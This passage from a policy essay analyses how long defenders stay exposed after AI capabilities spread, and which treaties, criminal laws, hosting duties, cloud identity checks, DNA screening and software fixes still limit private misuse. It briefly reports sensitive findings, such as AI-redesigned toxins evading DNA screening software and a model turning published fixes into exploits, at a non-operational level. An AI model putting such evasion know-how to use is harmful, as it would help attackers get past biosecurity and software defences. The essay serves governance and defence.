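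People with small budgets may also gain less than the headline rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important improvements save more computation in larger training runs. For example, switching to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, made training about 6 times as efficient in a tiny run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

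Copying a stronger model's answers can reduce the computation a smaller developer needs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that the saving is several-fold but probably not tenfold.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Let A be the adaptation time and L the month in which private actors first get a capability, both counted in months from its first appearance in a closed model. Private actors can use the capability against unprepared defenders for

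exposed period = max(0, A − L).

Suppose defenders need 18 months to adapt to a new capability, and a developer publishes a model with that capability after six months, close to the release lag AISI measured for hacking. Defenders are then exposed for 18 − 6 = 12 months.

Suppose a regime covers every developer and none of them publishes such a model. Private actors then have to wait until the model leaks or they can afford to train it themselves. If training costs $100 million at first and the cost falls threefold a year, it reaches $1 million after ln 100 ÷ ln 3 = 4.2 years, or about 50 months. A rich criminal group might be able to pay that. Defenders finished adapting at month 18, so without a leak the exposed period is zero.

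If one uncovered developer publishes a model with the capability at month 9, private actors no longer need to train their own. The exposed period is then 18 − 9 = 9 months, even if every other developer obeys the rules. The rules still shorten it by three months, because private actors would have had the capability at month 6 without them.

| Situation | A | L | Exposed months |
|---|---|---|---|
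| No regime, release at month 6 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Every developer covered, cost falls threefold a year | 18 | 50 | 0 |
| One uncovered developer releases at month 9 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Every developer covered, cost falls tenfold a year | 18 | 24 | 0 |
| Same, but a private group has $10 million to spend | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Every developer covered, cost falls sixtyfold a year | 18 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Every developer covered, but weights leak at month 3 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
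| Uncovered release at month 9, fast defenders | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Uncovered release at month 9, slow defenders | 36 | 9 | 27 |

With a private budget of $1 million, full coverage keeps the exposed period at zero unless the cost falls more than about 22-fold a year. That rate is above Epoch AI's best guess but within its range. The $1 million would also have to cover staff, data and failed experiments, so a real group would probably have to wait longer than the table shows.

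Leaks are a more serious problem for the regime. If the chance of a leak were one in five each year, the chance of one before month 18 would be 28 percent, and the exposed period would average 2.7 months across all cases. That is still much shorter than the nine months of exposure when one developer is not covered.

Full coverage also has to include more developers as training gets cheaper. If the cost falls threefold a year, it reaches $10 million after 25 months. Many more companies and some universities could then train the model, and any of them could publish it, so a list of developers that was complete when the capability first appeared would be incomplete.

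### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that all defenders finish adapting on the same day. But a software company can send out a fix while a hospital is still running equipment that hasn't been updated for years. If defenders instead finished at random times averaging 18 months, under the constant-rate assumption researchers often use for waiting times, 28 percent would be ready by month 6 and 39 percent by month 9, so the extra three months would protect about one defender in nine.

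Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses the same assumption to work out how often a defender with early access benefits from it. Defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, attackers find a substitute for the withheld model at a rate λ, and the developer publishes after a time τ. The chance that a defender is ready before either of the other two events is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

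If defenders take two years on average, attackers take three months and the developer waits a year, the chance is only 11 percent. Even waiting forever would not raise it above one in nine. A year's head start achieves little if attackers move much faster than defenders.

Withholding a model can also slow the defenders. If they need the model to find their own flaws and cannot get it, delaying its release from month 6 to month 9 might lengthen their adaptation time from 18 months to 22, and the exposed period would rise from 12 months to 13. Commey finds more generally that restriction gives skilled attackers an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

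Releasing a model's weights makes the full difference to someone who could never have stolen or copied the model. It makes less difference to a skilled attacker, who in Commey's baseline, which is also illustrative, has a 61 percent chance of finding a substitute within a year. Withholding the weights therefore probably delays a lone fraudster more than a state's hackers. This is encouraging for rules aimed at private misuse, but those rules would do less against the best-organised private groups.

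Defenders can also start early. If they learn from testing that a capability is six months away and begin work then, they finish at month 12 instead of 18. The uncovered release at month 9 then leaves three exposed months instead of nine. Toner recommends this kind of forecasting, along with modest delays to release, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

Publishing a security fix can put users at risk until they install it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit. For flaws like these, defenders need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it.

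The formula also covers only one capability. If a new one appeared every six months and each left defenders exposed for nine, they would usually face one or two at once, and the exposure would never end. Each might also take longer to deal with, since the same people would often have to work on both.

### Delay and prevention

Even with every developer covered, the regime in the example only delays private actors' access to the capability until month 50. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly suggests that limits on computing power may determine "not whether but *when*" capabilities become available, and that society has to use the delay to prepare.

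Toner argues that permanent prevention would become steadily more intrusive. She imagines that a bomb needs less uranium each year. Governments could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually anyone with a large enough plot of land would come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Something similar could happen with AI chips. If a training run needs 10,000 H100s today and the number falls by two-thirds each year, it will need about 14 in six years, below the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

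This argument is strong against relying on permanent control of a fixed capability, but much weaker against a rule that only needs to last until defenders are ready, as in the example. It doesn't apply to limits on the most advanced models of the day, which will still need enormous data centres.

For some harms there may be no good defence to wait for. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. In such cases A has no upper limit, so the exposed period has no end and a later release only postpones its start. Over ten years, private actors would have the capability for 114 months if a developer published it at month 6, and for 70 months if they had to wait until month 50. If one developer not covered by the rules released it at month 9, they would have it for 111 months, removing nearly all the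 benefit of the other developers' restraint.

Delay can still be very valuable, because nobody suffers the harm during the extra 44 months and somebody may find a defence in that time. But the case for strict rules changes when no defence exists. A government can accept that hacking capabilities will spread and try to be ready first, but with a weapon nobody can defend against, it has to decide how much restriction it will accept, and for how long, to keep the capability from spreading at all. Pilz and colleagues want governments to respond early to capabilities of this kind.

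Later rules can't change when developers published existing models. If defenders need 18 months from Mythos Preview's announcement in April 2026 to adapt to its hacking skills, GLM-5.3 will leave them exposed until October 2027, whatever restrictions governments place on developers. Adapting six months faster would end the exposure in April 2027. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) urges governments to reduce the harm from a given spread of AI as well as trying to limit the spread, which becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

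A published model can also become more dangerous without another release. Toner warns that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. If the technique worked on models people can run at home, private actors might get the new capability as soon as the developers of closed models did. L would then be zero, and the exposed period would equal the full adaptation time.

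## Rules and defences that act on users, suppliers and targets

Once a model is public, governments can still prosecute the people who misuse it, regulate the businesses those people depend on, and help likely victims protect themselves. Governments already do all of this to keep chemical, biological and nuclear weapons away from private groups, and two international agreements require them to.

### Agreements that make governments police private groups

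In April 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every government to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all UN members, so no country could avoid the duties by not joining a treaty, as Myanmar has done with the Ottawa Treaty. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, calls this "international legislation". He notes that the spread of these weapons to private groups was not on the international agenda until the attacks of September 11, 2001.

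*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) forbids governments to support any non-state actor that is trying to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments must also pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring, possessing, moving or using these weapons, and the laws must cover attempts, accomplices and financiers. They must also account for and guard related materials, police their borders for smuggling, and check exports and their end users.

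The Ottawa Treaty's ban on assistance and its penal clause are rough equivalents of the first two duties, but the treaty has nothing like the third. It doesn't require governments to keep track of fertiliser, detonators or old artillery shells, which armed groups use to make mines.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, covers materials. Each State Party must ensure that people on its territory use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. It must also make the Convention's prohibitions part of its criminal law and apply that law to its citizens abroad. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and monitors how well governments comply.

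Suspects also find it harder to find refuge when countries have matching criminal laws, because a country will often refuse to extradite someone for an act that is legal under its own laws. Smith (1995), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Tool for Combating Chemical Terrorism*, gives the example of Croatia, which had recently refused on these grounds to extradite to the United States a person wanted for helping Iran's alleged chemical weapons programme.

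### How far governments have complied

In November 2025, the United Nations counted 185 reports to the Security Council on Resolution 1540, with eight states still to submit one. But a report can describe measures that a government only plans to take, so the count is weak evidence of enforcement.

Other signs are less encouraging. According to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have national export control laws. Costa Rica was still writing its national plan for Resolution 1540 in April 2026, 22 years after the Security Council adopted it. The committee that oversees the resolution had vacancies among its experts, and in March the United States gave the committee's annual briefing because the Council hadn't yet appointed the year's committee chairs.

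The record for the Chemical Weapons Convention is more detailed. OPCW (2026) reports that 131 of the 193 States Parties have laws covering all the basic measures, 36 have laws covering some of them, and 26 have no such law or haven't reported one. The basic measures include definitions, a system for controlling chemicals, prohibitions, penalties and a national office to deal with the OPCW.

In 2013 only 107 states had laws covering everything, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The number has since risen by about two a year, and at that rate the remaining 62 states would need about another thirty years. The figures also rely on governments' own reports. Of the 27 states without a reported law in July 2025, only nine answered the OPCW's request for an update.

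Of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members, 68 percent have full legislation. By the ICRC's count, about 72 percent of the Ottawa Treaty's members have reported sufficient laws. The two standards differ, and the chemical convention's is probably stricter. Still, weak legislation doesn't seem to be why mines are harder to control than chemical weapons.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995. OPCW's *The Sarin Gas Attack in Japan and the Related Forensic Investigation* (2001) reports that the two attacks killed 19 people and that about five thousand people became sick in Tokyo.

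Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention two years before the Tokyo attack, but the treaty was not yet in force, and making chemical weapons was not a crime in Japan. Victor Sidel, a doctor whose commentary appeared alongside Smith's, thought the right laws might well have prevented the attack. He argued that the police had trouble mounting an intensive investigation into earlier suspected releases because production was legal.

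This is plausible, but it may overstate the importance of the missing law. The police already had about seven killings in Matsumoto to investigate, yet the sect remained free for another nine months. A law against production would have helped most after the sect had set up a laboratory but before anyone died.

Japan enacted a chemical weapons law on April 5, just 16 days after the Tokyo attack. According to the economy ministry's page *Chemical Weapons*, the controls on sarin and similar chemicals took effect a month later, without waiting for the Convention. Japan has had no comparable attack since, but such attacks are so rare that it might not have had one even without the law.

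The sect had spent an estimated $30 million, which very few private groups could match, and employed many scientists. It still failed when it tried to spray botulinum toxin near the Japanese parliament, because the toxin didn't work.

### Islamic State

Islamic State had facilities and staff as well as money. When it captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, it took over the university's laboratories, equipment and chemicals, according to *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq* by UNITAD, the UN team that investigated the group's crimes. Islamic State's payroll listed more than 1,000 fighters involved in making weapons of all kinds, and it advertised for scientists, UN News reports in *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*.

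On March 8, 2016, the group fired 42 projectiles at the Iraqi town of Taza Khurmatu, and at least 27 of them contained sulfur mustard, a blistering agent. The attack killed two children and injured thousands of people. The UN team found evidence of at least 12 other attacks in Iraq and had unconfirmed reports of 35 more. In Syria, OPCW (2024) found reasonable grounds to believe that the group had used sulfur mustard at Marea in September 2015. In 2017, the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy, drew on a dataset that lists more attacks, 76 across the two countries, but the dataset relies on news reports and social media, and many of the incidents lacked independent verification.

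Iraq was a party to the Convention throughout, but its police could not enforce a law in Mosul while Islamic State held the city. Military force ended the programme. American special forces captured one of its leading figures in February 2016, and his interrogation led to airstrikes on its sites. The dataset contains no attacks between mid-2017, when Islamic State lost Mosul, and October of that year, even though the group was still fighting for its remaining territory.

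Criminal law has done little since. The head of the UN team said that, to his knowledge, courts anywhere had "rarely" if ever tried a non-state actor for using chemical weapons. The team had identified 21 people of interest, some of them living in third countries, which could still prosecute them if their laws cover crimes committed abroad.

In July 2017 the Australian police stopped two brothers in Sydney who were trying to build a device to release a toxic gas. A contact in Syria had sent them instructions over the internet, and they had bought some of the ingredients locally, but the police said the brothers were "a mile and a half away" from a working device. If a language model had supplied the instructions, they would still have had to obtain the materials and build the device.

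Islamic State also found a substitute for its chemical weapons. In early 2017 it began systematically dropping small bombs from commercial drones, which were cheaper and easier to use and frightened soldiers just as much. Even when controls on one weapon succeed, a group can still use another to similar effect.

### Whether the Ottawa Treaty is a typical case

The Ottawa Treaty is typical in being hard to enforce on rebel-held land. The Chemical Weapons Convention had the same problem in Mosul. States have also been among the worst offenders under both treaties. OPCW investigators have identified those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria in five reports, and in four of them they named the Syrian armed forces.

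But mines are a hard case for supply controls. A pressure plate is easy to make, the explosives have ordinary uses, and a buried mine is useful to a small force defending its territory. Sulfur mustard is easier to control because making it takes a laboratory, specialist staff and somewhere safe to work, and it gave Islamic State little that ordinary shells did not. Nuclear material is easier still. Russell points out that American rules limit how much uranium a person may buy or possess, which is practical because few people have any reason to want it.

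Armed groups use mines in about 13 countries, while very few have used chemical weapons on any scale. The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably part of the reason, since it led governments to destroy stockpiles and monitor sales of ingredients. But mines would be more common than nerve agents even if neither treaty existed, so the difference in use doesn't measure what the Convention achieved.

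This kind of control is easier to apply to some kinds of AI misuse than to others. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs laboratory materials as well as a model, and governments can control those much as they control chemicals. A fraudster who already has a model needs little more than a list of victims. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes its weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". The same is true of other laws, and some kinds of misuse have no good chokepoint left.

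### Offences for misuse and for abusive tools

Most serious misuse of AI was already a crime before anyone used AI for it. Hacking a bank is illegal whether a person or a model writes the code. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, already obliges its member governments to punish private people over software. It requires them to criminalise hacking. With some exceptions, they must also criminalise making or supplying programs designed mainly for hacking, if the maker or supplier intends someone to use them for a crime.

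Legislators have added offences where existing law did not cover misuse of AI. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI.

The UK went further and made some of the tools illegal. Legislation on crime and policing that the government introduced in February 2025 makes it an offence to possess, create or distribute an AI tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The government called the offence the first of its kind in the world. It seems to cover the custom models that the IWF found on a dark-web forum.

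The offence works much like a ban on possessing a chemical weapon, because the police can act before there is a victim. If they seize a computer with such a model on it, prosecutors don't have to prove that the owner made any particular image. The offence also lets prosecutors charge someone who makes and shares the models but keeps no images.

Banning these tools carries a legal risk, because someone has to test whether ordinary models can make the same images, and making them is a crime. The government later proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection groups run these tests, which could help developers fix a model before they publish it.

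The offence is too new for anyone to know how much it deters. It doesn't cover an ordinary image model that nobody has adapted for abuse, although using one to make abuse images is also illegal. The greater limitation is that the police won't usually learn what is on a private computer unless its owner shares something, buys something or becomes a suspect for another reason.

Criminal offences also do little against someone in a country that won't investigate. Longer prison sentences don't help either when the police can't identify the attacker, as in most of the recent hacks on South Korean financial companies.

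### Duties on sites that host models

A hosting site can remove an abusive model before more people download it. Few laws are written specifically for model files, so governments mostly rely on general rules for online platforms.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to provide a way to report illegal content. A host that knows about such content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. The UK's Online Safety Act requires sites where users share content to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material. Its maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request, but it doesn't apply to the models that make such images.

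These laws work best against an abusive model where the model itself is illegal, as in the UK. A general-purpose model with its safeguards removed is usually legal, so a host has no general duty to take it down.

The clearest evidence about hosting sites suggests that a small site can respond quickly when its income is at risk. Civitai, a popular American site for sharing image models, had for years let users post models that imitated real people. In May 2025, it banned these models after payment companies objected to its content. In July, it blocked visitors from the UK, saying it could not afford to comply with the Online Safety Act.

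That same July, however, the technology news site 404 Media reported that users had saved copies of the models before the ban and, in an organised effort, moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Governments can put pressure on Hugging Face too, because it has staff, investors and customers. But people can also share files directly with one another, without any company that could receive a complaint.

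Removing a model from websites probably works best against casual users. A teenager who can't find it through a search engine may give up, while a member of a dark-web forum already knows where to look. Acting before many people have downloaded the model would also help.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

Companies that rent out computers for running large models could ask customers who they are. Banks already do this to prevent money laundering, and some businesses do it to prevent the spread of weapons. According to UNODA, the delivery company DHL checks shipments, customers and suppliers against sanctions lists. The OPCW has been drafting guidelines to help small chemical companies check their customers.

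In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used for hacking. The proposal relied partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later, and it has apparently never become a final rule. The department's interim rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips instead addresses Chinese developers who rent computing power that they aren't allowed to buy.

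There is little direct evidence of how much such checks would reduce misuse. They might have helped after the South Korean bank attacks, in which the hacker seems to have reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller. If that reseller had verified its customers and kept records, the police would have had a name to investigate, although it might have been false.

Criminals can evade identity checks by using stolen identities or choosing a provider in a country that doesn't require the checks. Someone running a small model on a gaming computer doesn't need a provider. Identity checks would therefore apply mainly to models as large as K3, and their value depends on how much more dangerous those models are than the ones people can run at home.

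The checks also reveal only limited information. A cloud company may know that a customer rented 24 chips for a week without knowing which model ran on them. It could learn more by inspecting customers' work, but hospitals and banks would object, with good reason.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, do this voluntarily. The same checks apply whether a scientist, a textbook or an open-weight model suggested the order.

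Legal requirements to screen orders for synthetic DNA are weak. In 2024 the US government issued a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. It never applied to buyers without federal funding, who are the more likely source of private misuse, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The UK's guidance is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its draft Biotech Act.

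Tests show why voluntary screening isn't enough. In an experiment arranged with the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for parts of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, and 36 filled them. The experiment showed that experts could easily defeat many companies' checks, but not that an ordinary criminal could have built the virus, which takes great skill.

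AI can make screening harder, but it can also help improve screening. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that common screening software missed many of them. They told the software's makers before publishing, and after an update the programs caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Nobody made the redesigned toxins, so it is unclear how many would have been dangerous.

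A customer can look for a company that doesn't screen orders, and laboratories can buy machines to make short pieces of DNA in-house. Compulsory screening in only one country would not stop either. But DNA is still a much better point of control than the model, because far fewer companies make DNA than there are people who can download a model, and each DNA order has a delivery address.

### Defences that work against any attacker

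Clearing mines and giving artificial legs to people injured by them helps just as much whether an army or a rebel group laid the mines. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* describes helping victims and cleaning up the environment as "positive obligations" of humanitarian disarmament. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly provides help for states that suffer a chemical attack, including one by terrorists.

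Fixing a software flaw is the closest counterpart to clearing a mine. The fix protects against every attacker who would have used that flaw, whatever model they have and wherever they run it. It is better than demining in one way, because a company can fix the flaw once and send the update to millions of computers.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-known attempt to give defenders a head start. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws before criminals had anything comparable. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

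Anthropic said that in early results the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in a single version of Firefox.

At the time of the announcement, more than 99 percent of the flaws Anthropic had found were unfixed. After a flaw is found, somebody still has to confirm the report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and a model can generate reports faster than they can read them.

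Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic had a good reason to restrict the model, because attackers need working exploits. But the defenders who received it may have gained less than the totals suggest, because they mainly need to find the flaws.

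The head start was also short, ending when Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August. By then, the organisations in Glasswing had probably fixed many of their worst flaws. How much everyone else benefited depended on how quickly they installed the updates, because GLM-5.3 can turn published fixes into attacks.

Glasswing could do least for organisations with poor basic security. These may have included some of the South Korean banks attacked that autumn, and a more secure browser would not have made up for their poor security. A government inspection or money for more security staff might help such a bank more than access to the most advanced model.

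Glasswing was voluntary, and Anthropic chose who took part. Some governments are beginning to make parts of this work compulsory. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 2027, they must also handle flaws and provide security updates throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years. The Act covers small manufacturers that no AI company would invite into a programme like Glasswing, but it doesn't require users such as hospitals to install the updates.

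Other defences resemble victim assistance. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious payments. Victims don't have to show whether the fraudster used AI. The IWF gives platforms digital fingerprints of known abuse imagery so that they can block copies. This spares victims some of the repeated sharing, but it can't recognise newly generated images.

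### What works against a private copy, and what a treaty could require

When someone runs a model on their own computer, the measures that still work against misuse are mostly those applied elsewhere, such as at a DNA supplier, at a bank or on the computer under attack.

| Measure | Does it work when the model runs on a private machine? | Could a treaty require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Offences for harmful acts | Yes, if the police can identify the offender | Yes, as the Budapest Convention already does for hacking |
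| Offences for possessing abusive tools | Only if the police find the machine | Yes |
| Duties on hosting sites | Only before the download | Yes, but sites elsewhere could keep the files |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | No, unless the machine is rented | Yes |
| DNA screening | Yes | Yes |
| Fixing software flaws | Yes, once users install the fix | Partly, through duties on manufacturers |
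| Help for victims | Yes | Yes |

Treaties between states could require nearly all of these measures, which is evidence against the claim that such treaties can't affect what private people do. A government can make a DNA company check its orders without finding the user of a private model. But suppliers offer the fewest opportunities for control in fraud and abuse imagery, where investigators see the most misuse. In those areas, governments have to rely more on detection, payment companies and platforms, and on limiting the harm to victims.

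Resolution 1540 already gives governments a legal basis for controls related to biological weapons. It covers materials and "technology" that could help someone make these weapons and that appear on a government's control list or in a relevant treaty. If a government listed a pathogen-design AI model, the resolution would arguably require it to control that model. The same reasoning might support a duty to screen DNA orders, though the resolution doesn't mention them and leaves governments wide discretion.

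A similar resolution on AI and hacking would bind countries that refused to join a treaty, including any with developers the treaty therefore didn't cover. The United States and China could each veto it, but officials in both countries have said they want to keep dangerous capabilities from non-state actors. The two governments would probably find it easier to agree on criminal laws and the protection of hospitals and power stations than on limits to what their companies may publish.

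Agreed rules can take years to reach national law. In November 2019 the Chemical Weapons Convention's members agreed to add new substances to its strictest list, and the change entered into force in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm for only 82 of the 193 member states that the change had taken effect in national law. An AI agreement that named particular models would be out of date long before most governments had acted on it. Duties that don't depend on the model, such as screening DNA orders or supplying security updates, would last longer, although the lists of dangerous sequences used in screening would still need regular revision.
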